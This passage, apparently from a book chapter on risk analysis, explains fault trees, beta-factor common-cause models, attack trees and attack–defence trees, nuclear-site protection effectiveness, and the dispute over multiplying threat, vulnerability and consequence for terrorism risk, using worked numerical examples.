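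Teaching slides by Lunt give a small fault tree for a fire-protection system. The top event, the failure to be explained, is that the system does not respond to a fire. This happens if the water system fails to activate or the detection system misses the fire. The water system fails if the pump does not start or the nozzles are blocked. The detection system fails only if it detects neither heat nor smoke. Failures that the analyst does not break down further, such as blocked nozzles, are basic events.

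Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does. Some trees also have voting gates, which *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) defines as needing at least k of N events, such as two failed sensors out of three.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, all of which are necessary for that combination to cause it. The fire system has three: failure of the pump, failure of the nozzles, and failure of both the heat and smoke detectors. Engineers look first at the sets with only one event, because a single failure is enough to cause the top event.

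To put made-up numbers on the tree, suppose that in a fire the pump fails with probability 0.01, the nozzles with 0.002, the heat detector with 0.05 and the smoke detector with 0.04. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies, so both detectors fail with probability 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. For the OR gates, the analyst multiplies the chances that nothing goes wrong and subtracts the result from 1:

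P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.01396

Adding the three probabilities gives 0.014, which is close enough when failures are rare. The tree also shows where money would help. Halving the pump's failure rate would lower the total by more than a third, while perfect detectors would lower it by only a seventh.

Now suppose that both detectors depend on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.001. An analyst who works up the tree one gate at a time would find that heat detection fails with probability 0.05095 and smoke detection with probability 0.04096, and would multiply them to get 0.0021. The true figure is about 0.0030, because this calculation treats the detectors as if each had its own power supply. Minimal cut sets avoid the mistake by making the power supply a set by itself, with probability 0.001. The two detectors form another set, with probability 0.002.

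### The beta factor

The engineer knows about the power supply and can draw it as a common cause. Many other common causes are hard to list in advance, such as a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake on every pump. The beta-factor model covers them with one number, β, the share of each part's failures whose cause disables all the redundant parts together. These shared failures are added to the tree as an extra basic event. *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a sealing function that fails if the seals fail independently or if a common cause disables them.

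If each of two parts fails with probability Q, the model gives:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each part fails with probability Q = 0.001 and the failures are independent, both parts fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of failures are shared, shared failures disable both parts with probability 0.0001, and independent failures do so with probability less than 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about a hundred times as often as the simple product implies.

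The first term also changes which improvements are worth making. Under independence, a third part would reduce the failure probability from one in a million to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model it would barely help, because the shared causes would disable the third part too. Halving each part's failure probability would cut the joint probability to about half, rather than to the quarter that independence predicts. Cutting β from 10% to 1%, perhaps by buying the parts from different makers, would reduce it about ninefold. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists several successors to the model, including the alpha-factor model, which allows a shared cause to disable some parts and spare others.

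Engineers can estimate β from failure records. They classify each event by how many similar components failed (Zio, 2026). When a report is ambiguous, they assign a probability to each reading, so an event might add 0.7 to the count of double failures and 0.3 to the count of single ones. Suppose the records for a pair of pumps contain 180 single failures and 10 double failures. That makes 200 individual pump failures, of which 20 were shared, so β is about 10%. Where records are scarce, engineers can score the design against a checklist of protective measures, which often gives a cautious estimate.

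### When the opponent reads the design

Counting past failures works for accidents because their causes will probably continue at similar rates, but sabotage need not follow the record. Suppose both pumps take their signals from one control panel, which has accounted for a tenth of past pump failures. A saboteur who has seen the wiring diagram would attack the panel every time. If the attack works half the time, the chance that an attack disables both pumps is 0.5. An engineer can't derive that figure from either the 0.001 or the 10% in the records.

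Failure records are still useful to the defender. A panel that has stopped both pumps by accident is an obvious target for sabotage, and separate panels would protect against both accidents and sabotage. For redundant software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, emphasise finding the coupling mechanisms through which one cause can make several components fail. These mechanisms are part of the design, so engineers can look for them whether or not anyone has exploited them. But past failure rates do not show how often an informed attacker would use them, and the most dangerous one may never have caused an accidental failure, as with the dormant software defect in the root name servers.

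### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) applied the same kind of diagram to deliberate attacks, with the attacker's goal at the top. In his example the goal is to open a safe, and the attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. These alternatives are joined by OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must both listen to the conversation and get the owner to say the combination, so these two steps are joined by AND.

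Schneier puts a cost on each basic step and works upwards. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In the example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the whole attack rises only to $60,000, because Schneier supposes that the attacker would then hire thugs to threaten the person instead. The last $20,000 increase in the bribe therefore adds no security. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would keep to bribery would have missed this, as with the two shops in the effort model.

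The tree also needs a description of the attacker. Terrorists may accept certain death and organised criminals may accept prison, while bored graduate students will usually avoid bribery and blackmail. Schneier recommends asking other people to add to the tree, and admits there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. A forgotten attack can only make the system look safer than it is, since the attacker might prefer it to everything in the tree.

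Mauw and Oostdijk generalised the calculation in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). In their scheme, an analyst chooses a quantity to measure and two operations, one for AND and one for OR, and then combines values from the bottom of the tree to the top. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) credits them with pioneering the approach that most research in the field now follows. Some common choices are:

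| Quantity | At an AND gate | At an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's lowest cost | Add | Take the smallest |
| Shortest time, steps done one after another | Add | Take the smallest |
| Shortest time, steps done at once | Take the largest | Take the smallest |
| Attacker's highest chance of success | Multiply | Take the largest |

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, note that a fault tree can count as a special attack tree in which nature is the attacker. The OR operation then has to change, because nature does not choose the most promising failure. The analyst instead adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that would cause the top event.

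### Two options at 0.3

Suppose an attacker has two options, and each works with probability 0.3. The attack-tree rule takes the maximum, 0.3. The fault-tree rule for independent events gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Either can be right, depending on whether the attacker can try only one option or both.

If an attacker has two independent options, each with a 30% chance of working, a single blind attempt succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who can try both, or who can find out in advance which one works, succeeds 51% of the time. The gap widens with the number of options. With ten such options, a single blind attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who can check them all first succeeds 97% of the time.

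An attacker can resolve only some kinds of uncertainty in advance. If the 0.3 is the chance that a particular window is unlocked, a burglar can check beforehand. If it is the chance that an attempt to pick a lock succeeds, there may be nothing to check. Trying both options could help in either case, unless the first failure raises an alarm. If the defender catches the attacker after half of failed first attempts, the overall chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.41.

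The figure of 0.51 is also correct only if the two options succeed or fail independently. The attacker's chance stays at 0.3 if both work in exactly the same circumstances, and rises to 0.6 if they never work at the same time. A defender might therefore prefer two weaknesses with the same cause to two with different causes, although the usual advice is that redundant safeguards should not share a cause of failure.

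Analysts also have to agree on what the 0.3 refers to. Schneier suggests recording both the probability that an attack succeeds and the likelihood that an attacker will try it. The likelihood of an attempt is part of the threat and may fall to zero once a better option appears, so the largest of these likelihoods would not be a chance of success. *An ontological lens on attack trees* reports that researchers also disagree about what the tree's lowest nodes mean, with some treating them as actions and others as subgoals.

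### One badge for two obstacles

Working from the bottom up can also fail when one step helps in several branches. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describe an attacker who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door to enter an office. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. The attacker can instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80.

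At the turnstile the cheaper option is the distraction, at $30. At the door it is following an employee, at $80. The bottom-up calculation adds these and gives $110, but an attacker can get through both with one forged badge for $100. The badge is the more expensive choice at each obstacle, so the calculation discards it twice and never considers that the attacker would have to pay for it only once. (If each badge worked only once, $110 would be correct.)

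The error also affects estimates of a safeguard's value. If the company made its badges impossible to forge, the true cost of the cheapest attack would rise from $100 to $110. The bottom-up figure would stay at $110, which implies that the new badges are worthless.

The error can be larger for probabilities. Suppose a forged badge works with probability 0.5, and if it works at the turnstile it also works at the door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile and following an employee through the door each work with probability 0.6, independently. The bottom-up calculation picks the best option at each obstacle and multiplies 0.6 × 0.6 to get 0.36, but the best attack is to use the badge at both, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Ignoring a shared step when calculating an attacker's lowest cost or highest chance of success can only make the system look more secure than it is.

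Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg fix the problem by keeping more information at each level. For the pair of obstacles, they record four costs: $0 to pass neither, $80 for the door alone, $30 for the turnstile alone and $100 for both. The gate above can then use the $100. Because the number of entries doubles with each additional output the analyst tracks, they recommend dividing a large tree where few connections cross the cut. Their framework covers both the simple and the corrected calculation, as well as the failure probability of fault trees, so it shows which assumption about shared steps an analyst has made.

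### Adding the defender's moves

An attack–defence tree includes countermeasures, attacks on those countermeasures, and so on for as many rounds as the analyst wants. *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) proved that any such tree can be converted into a game in which two players move in turn and exactly one wins, and any such game into a tree, without changing which player can guarantee success.

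A move in a game is a choice between branches, with no direct equivalent of "do both", so the proof needed a way to represent AND. Kordy and colleagues turn an attacker's AND into a choice for the defender. If the attacker must both open a door and disable a camera, the defender picks which of the two the attacker attempts. The attacker can guarantee a win only if they can win either one. At an attacker's OR, the attacker picks the branch.

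The equivalence is exact, but it covers only which side can win for certain, not the probability that either side wins. Kordy and colleagues leave for later work costs, incomplete information and outcomes in which both sides gain or both lose. Without costs, a defender has no reason to leave out any countermeasure.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) adds a cost for each side. Its algorithms compute a Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between what the defender spends and what the cheapest remaining attack costs. For Schneier's safe, the front would include spending nothing and facing a $20,000 attack, and paying just enough to raise the bribe to $60,000. It would not include raising the bribe to $80,000, because the cheapest attack would still cost $60,000. In tests on randomly generated trees where no branches shared a step, the bottom-up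 method took less than a second on average, even with several hundred nodes. With shared steps, a slower method could take up to 30 minutes on trees of up to 325 nodes. These trees let the attacker respond to the defences, but finding the best plans for both sides when they have incomplete information requires the more general methods of game theory.

### The intruder's best path

Guards at nuclear sites face the same problem, and the standard measure of their effectiveness is a product. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a training course at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines it for a single route through a site:

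Effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means enough guards arrive in time to make the intruders stop and fight. Neutralisation means the guards then defeat them or drive them off. The probability of neutralisation is conditional on interruption, so the chain rule justifies multiplying the two probabilities.

Snell (2014), also of Sandia, works through one route intruders could take to sabotage a pump. They climb a fence (0.1 chance of detection), run across open ground (0.1), blow open a door (0.6), cross a building (0.1) and cut through an inner wall (0.7). The guards need 120 seconds to arrive, but the intruders would have only 105 seconds of work left when a sensor detected the cutting, so alarms from the wall onwards come too late to count. The chance of a timely alarm is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.71. In Snell's table, ten guards defeat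 seven intruders with probability 0.9, so the system's effectiveness is 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.64. With four guards, the chance of defeating the intruders would be only 0.06.

The sharp cutoff between timely and late alarms can greatly change the estimate of effectiveness. In another of Snell's examples, the third of five sensors detects intruders with probability 0.75. At that point, the intruders need about as much time to finish as the guards need to arrive. Snell gives the guards an even chance of arriving in time after that alarm and calculates an overall effectiveness of 0.56. With Snell's other figures unchanged, the result would be about 0.75 if the third alarm were counted as certainly in time and about 0.36 if it were counted as too late.

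All these numbers describe one route. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, writes that a typical facility has hundreds, and that intruders can use force, deceit or stealth on each. Analysts draw the site as a series of areas around the target and list every door, fence and wall between areas. They take the lowest effectiveness on any route as the effectiveness of the whole system. If three routes have effectiveness 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, the site scores 0.4, and improving either of the first two doesn't change that score. Using the lowest figure builds the intruder's choice of route into the multiplied estimate. It may underestimate protection against intruders who do not know the site, but analysts do not have to guess how often intruders will use each route.

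The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) still applies this principle to interruption, treating a design as inadequate if the chance of interrupting an adversary on the most vulnerable path is too low.

The correct method is to multiply the probabilities along each route and then take the lowest product. Suppose route A has a 0.7 chance of interruption and a 0.9 chance of neutralisation, for a product of 0.63. Route B has chances of 0.8 and 0.5, for a product of 0.40. An analyst who starts by looking for the lowest chance of interruption will choose route A and report 0.63, although an intruder would do better on route B. Taking the lowest value of each factor separately gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is not the product for either route.

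Even along one route, the two factors must describe the same attack. Matter's slides describe a "now-discredited" method of calculating interruption with one model, estimating neutralisation with another and multiplying the results. The course kept it only because full simulations were impractical in class. The IAEA recommends scenario analysis, in which experts, simulations or exercises play out a detailed attack and can estimate overall effectiveness directly. The scenario can include a diversion that draws guards away or an insider who helps the intruders, either of which could reduce both factors together.

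These calculations still limit how intruders can adapt. Analysts assess each site against a design basis threat, an official description of the capabilities and tactics of the attackers it must withstand. The intruders can choose any route, but they cannot respond to a larger guard force by bringing more people than the description allows. The calculations also assume that an attack occurs, so they do not show whether better protection would deter the intruders or lead them to attack another site.

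## The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

The calculations for guarded sites assume that intruders are already on their way. Deciding which sites or cities should get money also requires estimating how likely each attack is, which is the threat term in the TVC formula. American risk analysts argued for years about whether anyone can usefully assign a probability to a choice that a terrorist has yet to make, and then multiply it like the failure rate of a pump.

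### From floods to bioterrorism

The formula is much older than the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The National Academies tentatively trace it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, threat is the yearly chance that the river reaches a certain flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levees fail at that flow, and consequence is the damage behind them. Analysts can estimate all three from river records, soil tests and property data, although uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 is common even in mature assessments.

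A flood estimate can become wrong when people respond to protection. New levees encourage building on the flood plain, so reducing vulnerability can increase consequence. The National Academies nevertheless judged DHS's models of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes to be near the state of the art.

The US government formed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Brown and Cox, Congress urged DHS to work with the national laboratories, which proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that began with the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Infrastructure owners got a version of the TVC formula. A resource page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a seven-step method from 2006 that calculates risk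 as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years. For the 2006 assessment, which ranked 28 agents that terrorists might release, DHS built an event tree. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) includes a diagram of its stages, including how often a group starts an attack, its choice of target and agent, the release, and the medical response. Experts supplied the probabilities for all the branches, which covered the terrorists' decisions as well as chance events, such as whether anyone detects the release.

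### An output, not an input

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, objected in its 2008 review to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. Its committee wrote that, for problems this complex, the likelihood of each choice by the terrorists should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

Suppose, for example, that an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and one with agent B would kill 800, and experts expect terrorists to choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. The expected loss is 920 deaths per attack. A vaccine would cut the deaths from A to 100. If those percentages stay fixed, the expected loss falls to 380, so the vaccine saves 540 lives per attack. But if terrorists choose whichever agent kills more people, they use A before the vaccine and B after it. The loss then falls from 1,000 to 800, so the vaccine saves only 200 lives.

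The committee also objected that DHS had asked experts for a range of probabilities at each branch when a single average would have given the same result. (This holds only if the uncertainties at different branches are uncorrelated.) DHS published only relative risks, so readers could not tell whether the top-ranked agent was a large danger or merely the largest of 28 small ones. The tree also used the same probabilities for repeated attacks, although the committee expected every assumption to change after the first attack. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults.

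The committee offered three replacements: decision trees, game theory and a model in which the defender moves, then the attacker, then the defender again. It acknowledged in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that each might be inadequate on its own.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this criticism in a technical review of the committee's draft. Its officials wrote that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and reasoning before giving their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting in 2007 that an analyst could represent an adversary's decision process with a single number. DHS had also run a simpler analysis in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS accepted one of the alleged mathematical errors but wrote that it had not affected the results.

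Pollock's point is sound but limited. An expert who says 60% may have thought hard about what terrorists want, but that estimate applies only to the defences the expert had in mind. DHS would need a new one for every vaccine it considered buying. The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence. It shows that the ranking did not depend much on the method, but it does not show that either method could predict an attack.

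DHS had a better argument against the proposed replacements, which was that they assumed terrorists know which early choices will eventually do the most harm. DHS said that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences as terrorists perceive them, which DHS did not have. In the invented example, terrorists who wrongly believed that B was deadlier would choose B from the start, and the vaccine would save nobody.

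The National Academies returned to the question in their 2010 review of DHS and concluded that the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three terms depend on one another. They allowed that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities and multiply those. But the product could not so simply represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

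### Cox's objections

Cox criticized the formula itself in 2008, first with specific examples from RAMCAP and then on more general grounds. The objection about correlation is the easiest to check with numbers. Suppose an attacker strikes each of two targets on half of all days, and each target is vulnerable on half of all days. Target 1 is vulnerable on exactly the days it is attacked, while target 2 is vulnerable only on the days it is not, perhaps because its guards know when to expect trouble.

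| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss from a successful attack | 40 | 60 |
| Share of days with an attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of days when vulnerable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 10 | 15 |
| True average daily loss | 20 | 0 |

The product ranks target 2 higher, although attacks on it never succeed. An analyst who put all the money there would prevent no losses. RAND's conditional definition of vulnerability removes the error by assigning 1 to target 1 and 0 to target 2.

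Cox also objects that risks calculated this way cannot be added to get the total risk. If a hospital has two power lines and either can carry the whole load, losing one does no harm, so each line scores zero on consequence and their total is zero. Yet losing both could kill people. Brown and Cox make a similar objection about electricity grids, where an attack on a substation matters chiefly if it leads to a blackout. Analysts can avoid this error by scoring the system as a whole, but they then need a model of how its parts work together, such as a fault tree.

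The scores also do not show where to spend money. Suppose site A has a risk of $10 million a year and site B a risk of $4 million. With $1 million, the government could hire guards who would cut A's risk by 5%, or build a fence that would halve B's. The guards would save $500,000 a year and the fence $2 million, although A has the higher score. An analyst can compare the options by recalculating the product for each, but not from the original ranking alone.

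Cox's complaint that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous would apply to many other methods, but ambiguity is a particular problem for vulnerability. In the model of the thief, a lock of hardness 5 fails 29% of the time against 2 units of effort and 67% of the time against 10. Two analysts could agree on everything about the lock and still estimate different vulnerabilities because they assumed different levels of effort.

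Cox's last objection, which the committee had already raised, is that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He argues that analysts should instead model how the opponent pursues its goals as it learns. He recommends two-level optimisation, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing a defence.

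### The defence of conditional probability

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) replied to critics of the bioterrorism assessment in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Neither side was detached. Steve Bennett had managed the assessment, and his co-authors Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled experts and reviewed the literature for DHS in 2008. Gerald Brown, one of the critics, had sat on the committee.

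Their central claim is that all probabilities are conditional on the analyst's current knowledge, for terrorism as much as for earthquakes or reactors. On this view, a 20% threat describes what an informed person should expect, and does not imply that terrorists act at random. A chess commentator can reasonably give a 70% chance that a grandmaster will castle next, even though the grandmaster chooses each move deliberately.

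This answers the objection that free choices cannot have probabilities. It also supports multiplying the three terms to estimate present risk, provided each term is conditional on the earlier ones. It doesn't support using the same product to value a new defence, because the defence may change the chance of an attack, as with the barriers discussed earlier. An analyst can estimate that chance both with and without the defence, but a single TVC score contains only one of the two estimates.

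Ezell and colleagues did not claim that probabilistic methods were enough by themselves, and doubted that any single method would be. They accepted that game theory could produce unexpected insights, but warned that these might be "for the wrong game in the first place".

### Rankings that attackers can read

Brown and Cox answered with a series of invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking and chooses the middle attack, because the defenders will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two look too difficult. The attacks that experts called most likely therefore never happen. In another case, an attacker with little idea of what will work copies whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

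These cases depend on an attacker who can see or guess the ranking. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, objects to such criticism on this ground and warns that it would lead to the conclusion that nobody should calculate probabilities at all. Keeping the ranking secret is a partial answer, because attackers who cannot read it can still look at where the guards are or assume that a government protects what it values most.

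Even without a leak, an attacker's success rate can differ from a site's average vulnerability. This happens when the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day and the attacker waits until it reaches some threshold. Suppose the chance is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%, so that the average is 50%. An attacker who strikes whenever the chance is at least 50% will succeed in 75% of attacks, while one who waits for at least 90% will succeed in 95% of attacks on the same site.

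Patience also changes the threat. Over 100 days, the less patient attacker strikes about 50 times and succeeds about 37 times, while the more patient one strikes about 10 times and succeeds 9 or 10 times. But if each attacker could strike only once, the patient one would be more dangerous. An analyst with good records of one group could measure its success rate without knowing its threshold, but that rate could be wrong if the group became more patient or a different group took its place.

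### What the attacker can find out

The most detailed case concerns two possible attacks, each of which would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. At the start, both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut the toll of either to 200,000.

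If the attacker can't learn anything more before choosing, they pick B, and the defender should prepare heavily for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise, the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Preparing heavily for B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

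Brown and Cox also give the attack probabilities for an attacker who can investigate both options and prefers A when both would work. The same arithmetic then gives the lives saved:

| What the attacker can learn | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Saved by preparing for B | Saved by preparing for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
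| Whether A and B will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

A defender who knows only the original 30% and 60% cannot tell which row applies. Brown and Cox conclude that the defender should hedge by choosing the defence whose worst result across the rows is best, which here is preparing for both. A defender willing to guess how likely each row is may disagree. If the top two rows are the only possibilities, preparing for both saves more lives on average only when the chance that the attacker can investigate B is above 62.5%. The defender can therefore still use a probability estimate in this example, but it must cover what the attacker might learn as well as what the attacker might do.

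The mistake here is leaving out the attacker's research. Multiplication is again not at fault, since every figure in the table comes from multiplying conditional probabilities by lives saved. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could account for the research with a decision tree or game tree.

However, they are wrong to claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks. The chance of an attempt falls from 1 to 0.72, because the attacker does not attack if neither plan will work. But every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Even with the best defence in each case, expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000.

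### Records that combine two kinds of attacker

Good records can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox imagine one who has data on more than 2,000 past attacks but does not know that some attackers were elite and others ordinary.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes / attempts | Attack B: successes / attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
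| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |

Attack B works better than attack A for both groups of attackers, but in the combined records A looks about four times as successful. A looks better only because elite attackers, who succeed more often at everything, almost always chose it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The defender who sees only the top row will strengthen defences against A and expect attackers who move to B to fail nine times out of ten. If everyone moved to B and each group kept its own success rate, the stronger defences would raise the share of attacks that succeed from 29% in the records to 49%.

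That forecast may also be wrong, because elite attackers chose A 1,000 times and B only 11 times, which is odd if B works so much better. Perhaps B takes more resources, or perhaps they used it only when an unusually good opportunity arose. In that case, the 91% would not hold for elite attackers whom the defender had pushed into using B, and the new defence might not backfire. This objection strengthens the general lesson, because even with the separate tables, a defender cannot predict the effect of a defence without knowing why attackers chose as they did.

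### The exchange of 2011

Ezell and Andrew Collins responded in a letter to the journal, calling it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) quote the letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* and reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Both statements are true. An analyst who suspects that terrorists have investigated a target can put a probability on that and average over the possibilities, as with the 62.5% above. The average is a legitimate expression of uncertainty, but it may be a poor guide to what the terrorists do.

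Ezell and Collins also complained that toy examples did not show that the critics' methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the claim that the product reliably ranks targets, but a counterexample does not show how often or how badly the ranking fails in practice. In their research example, a defender who relies on the simple estimate saves 36,000 fewer lives than the 576,000 possible, a loss of about 6%. In the example of the two targets, the defender wastes the entire budget. We cannot tell from invented numbers which result is more typical, or whether the alternatives do better with real data.

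The closest thing to real evidence was about political forecasting. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert judgement as showing that experts predict political events slightly less well than random guesses. The letter cites a military crisis-warning system with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system by Sean O'Brien, who found that naive models could come close to the targets largely by repeating the previous period's conditions. If conditions stay the same nine years out of ten, a model that only repeats the previous period's conditions will be right 90% of the time, but it will be useless for warning because it misses every outbreak and every end of a conflict.

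This is a good reason to distrust a high accuracy score, but it is only indirect evidence about the TVC formula, because forecasting a civil war differs from judging which of two ports a known group would prefer to attack. Brown and Cox also observe that nobody had shown that the framework performed better than chance. Neither side compared TVC rankings with later attacks.

### The case for multiplying

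John Mueller, who used a long chain of probabilities to argue that an atomic terrorist attack was very unlikely, made the opposite criticism of DHS. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) objected that officials often failed to multiply at all. DHS frequently scored vulnerability and consequence together on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two. A vulnerable and valuable target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 and outrank a less valuable one that terrorists were certain to attack.

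Mueller and Stewart are right that the sum does not measure expected loss. But if the adversary adapts, a threat of zero may mean only that the attacker has a better option for now. In the earlier example of shops with hardness 5 and 8, the thief does not visit the harder shop until its neighbour improves its security. Additive scoring would give such a target some money, but only by accident, because the score does not reflect how close the attacker is to switching.

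In place of the scales, Mueller and Stewart propose another product:

Benefit = chance of a successful attack × loss × reduction in risk

They apply it to the increase in American governments' annual spending on domestic security since 2001, which they estimate at $75 billion. They assume that older measures and public vigilance had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. They then calculate how high the threat would have to be for the new spending to pay for itself, rather than guessing the threat. For attacks that each cause $100 million in damage, the answer is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. For attacks on the scale of September 11, at $200 billion each, it is nearly one a year.

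Reversing the formula in this way avoids the disputed threat term, and the conclusion would be stronger if attackers shifted their effort to other targets. If that removed half the benefit, the reduction in risk would be 22.5%, and the spending would be justified only if at least 3,333 attacks of the smaller kind would have happened without it. It is harder to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the spending, because the historical record comes from a country that had defences. Mueller and Stewart reply that the plots exposed since 2001 would have done far less damage than the calculation requires, even if all had succeeded. Their reply is persuasive about attempted plots but less so about any that the defences deterred.

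They are less convincing when they infer the threat from insurance premiums. In 2009, the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. But the government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, so premiums did not have to cover the full risk. A terrorist would also not choose a median property.

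### Current practice

The US government still multiplies factors to estimate risk, although the factors are not always probabilities. *Danger Zone* describes how one part of the Defense Department applies the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, which the military first published in 2016. Specialists score the threat from a terrorist group and the pressure that American operations put on it. The difference between the two scores places the group in one of four categories, from 1 (the pressure exceeds the threat) to 4 (the threat is overwhelming or unchecked). The analysts multiply the category number by a consequence score, also from 1 to 4, to get a risk score between 1 and 16.

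The scores are labels for categories, so multiplying them does not give an expected loss. The example for a consequence of 1 is the 2000 bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, which killed 17 sailors, and the example for 4 is an existential threat, such as a large attack with weapons of mass destruction. An unchecked group capable of another attack like the *Cole* bombing scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a well-contained group that could threaten the country's existence scores 1 × 4 = 4. The two risks would be equal only if the first kind of attack were more likely than the second by the same factor by which the second is worse.

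Other official definitions of risk do not require multiplication. The Biden administration's main counterterrorism memorandum defined risk as a function of terrorists' intent and capability, the exposure of possible targets, and the host country's willingness and ability to act. But CISA's resource page still lists RAMCAP, which multiplies consequence, vulnerability and threat.

*Danger Zone* recommends calculating risk with statistical decision theory instead. The analyst lists the possible situations, such as a dormant cell or one that is planning an attack, and gives each a probability. The analyst then estimates the loss in each situation for every action the government could take, and uses the probabilities to average the losses for each action. Risk is then a property of an action, such as sending more surveillance aircraft, rather than of a place. This way, the analyst doesn't judge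 a defence by a score calculated without it. If the terrorists can observe the action, the analyst needs separate probabilities for each action, because a cell that sees the aircraft may change its plans.

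## How far real attackers shift

Real attackers adapt less reliably than the thief in the effort model, who noticed every new lock and always found the best response to it. A terrorist cell, for example, may fail to notice surveillance aircraft, or may have no other plan it could carry out. The size of the error from treating the threat as fixed depends on how reliably attackers adapt.

Attackers who shift may undo only part of a safeguard's protection. If a safeguard prevents 100 robberies at the places that have it, and 30 extra robberies happen elsewhere as a result, 30% of the gain is lost. In the example of the two shops, where the thief went next door, the share lost was 100%. It can exceed 100% if the replacement attacks do more harm than the ones prevented, and it is negative if the safeguard also reduces crime at places that don't have it. Speed matters too, because a safeguard that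 attackers need five years to get around may still be worth buying.

### Hijackings after metal detectors

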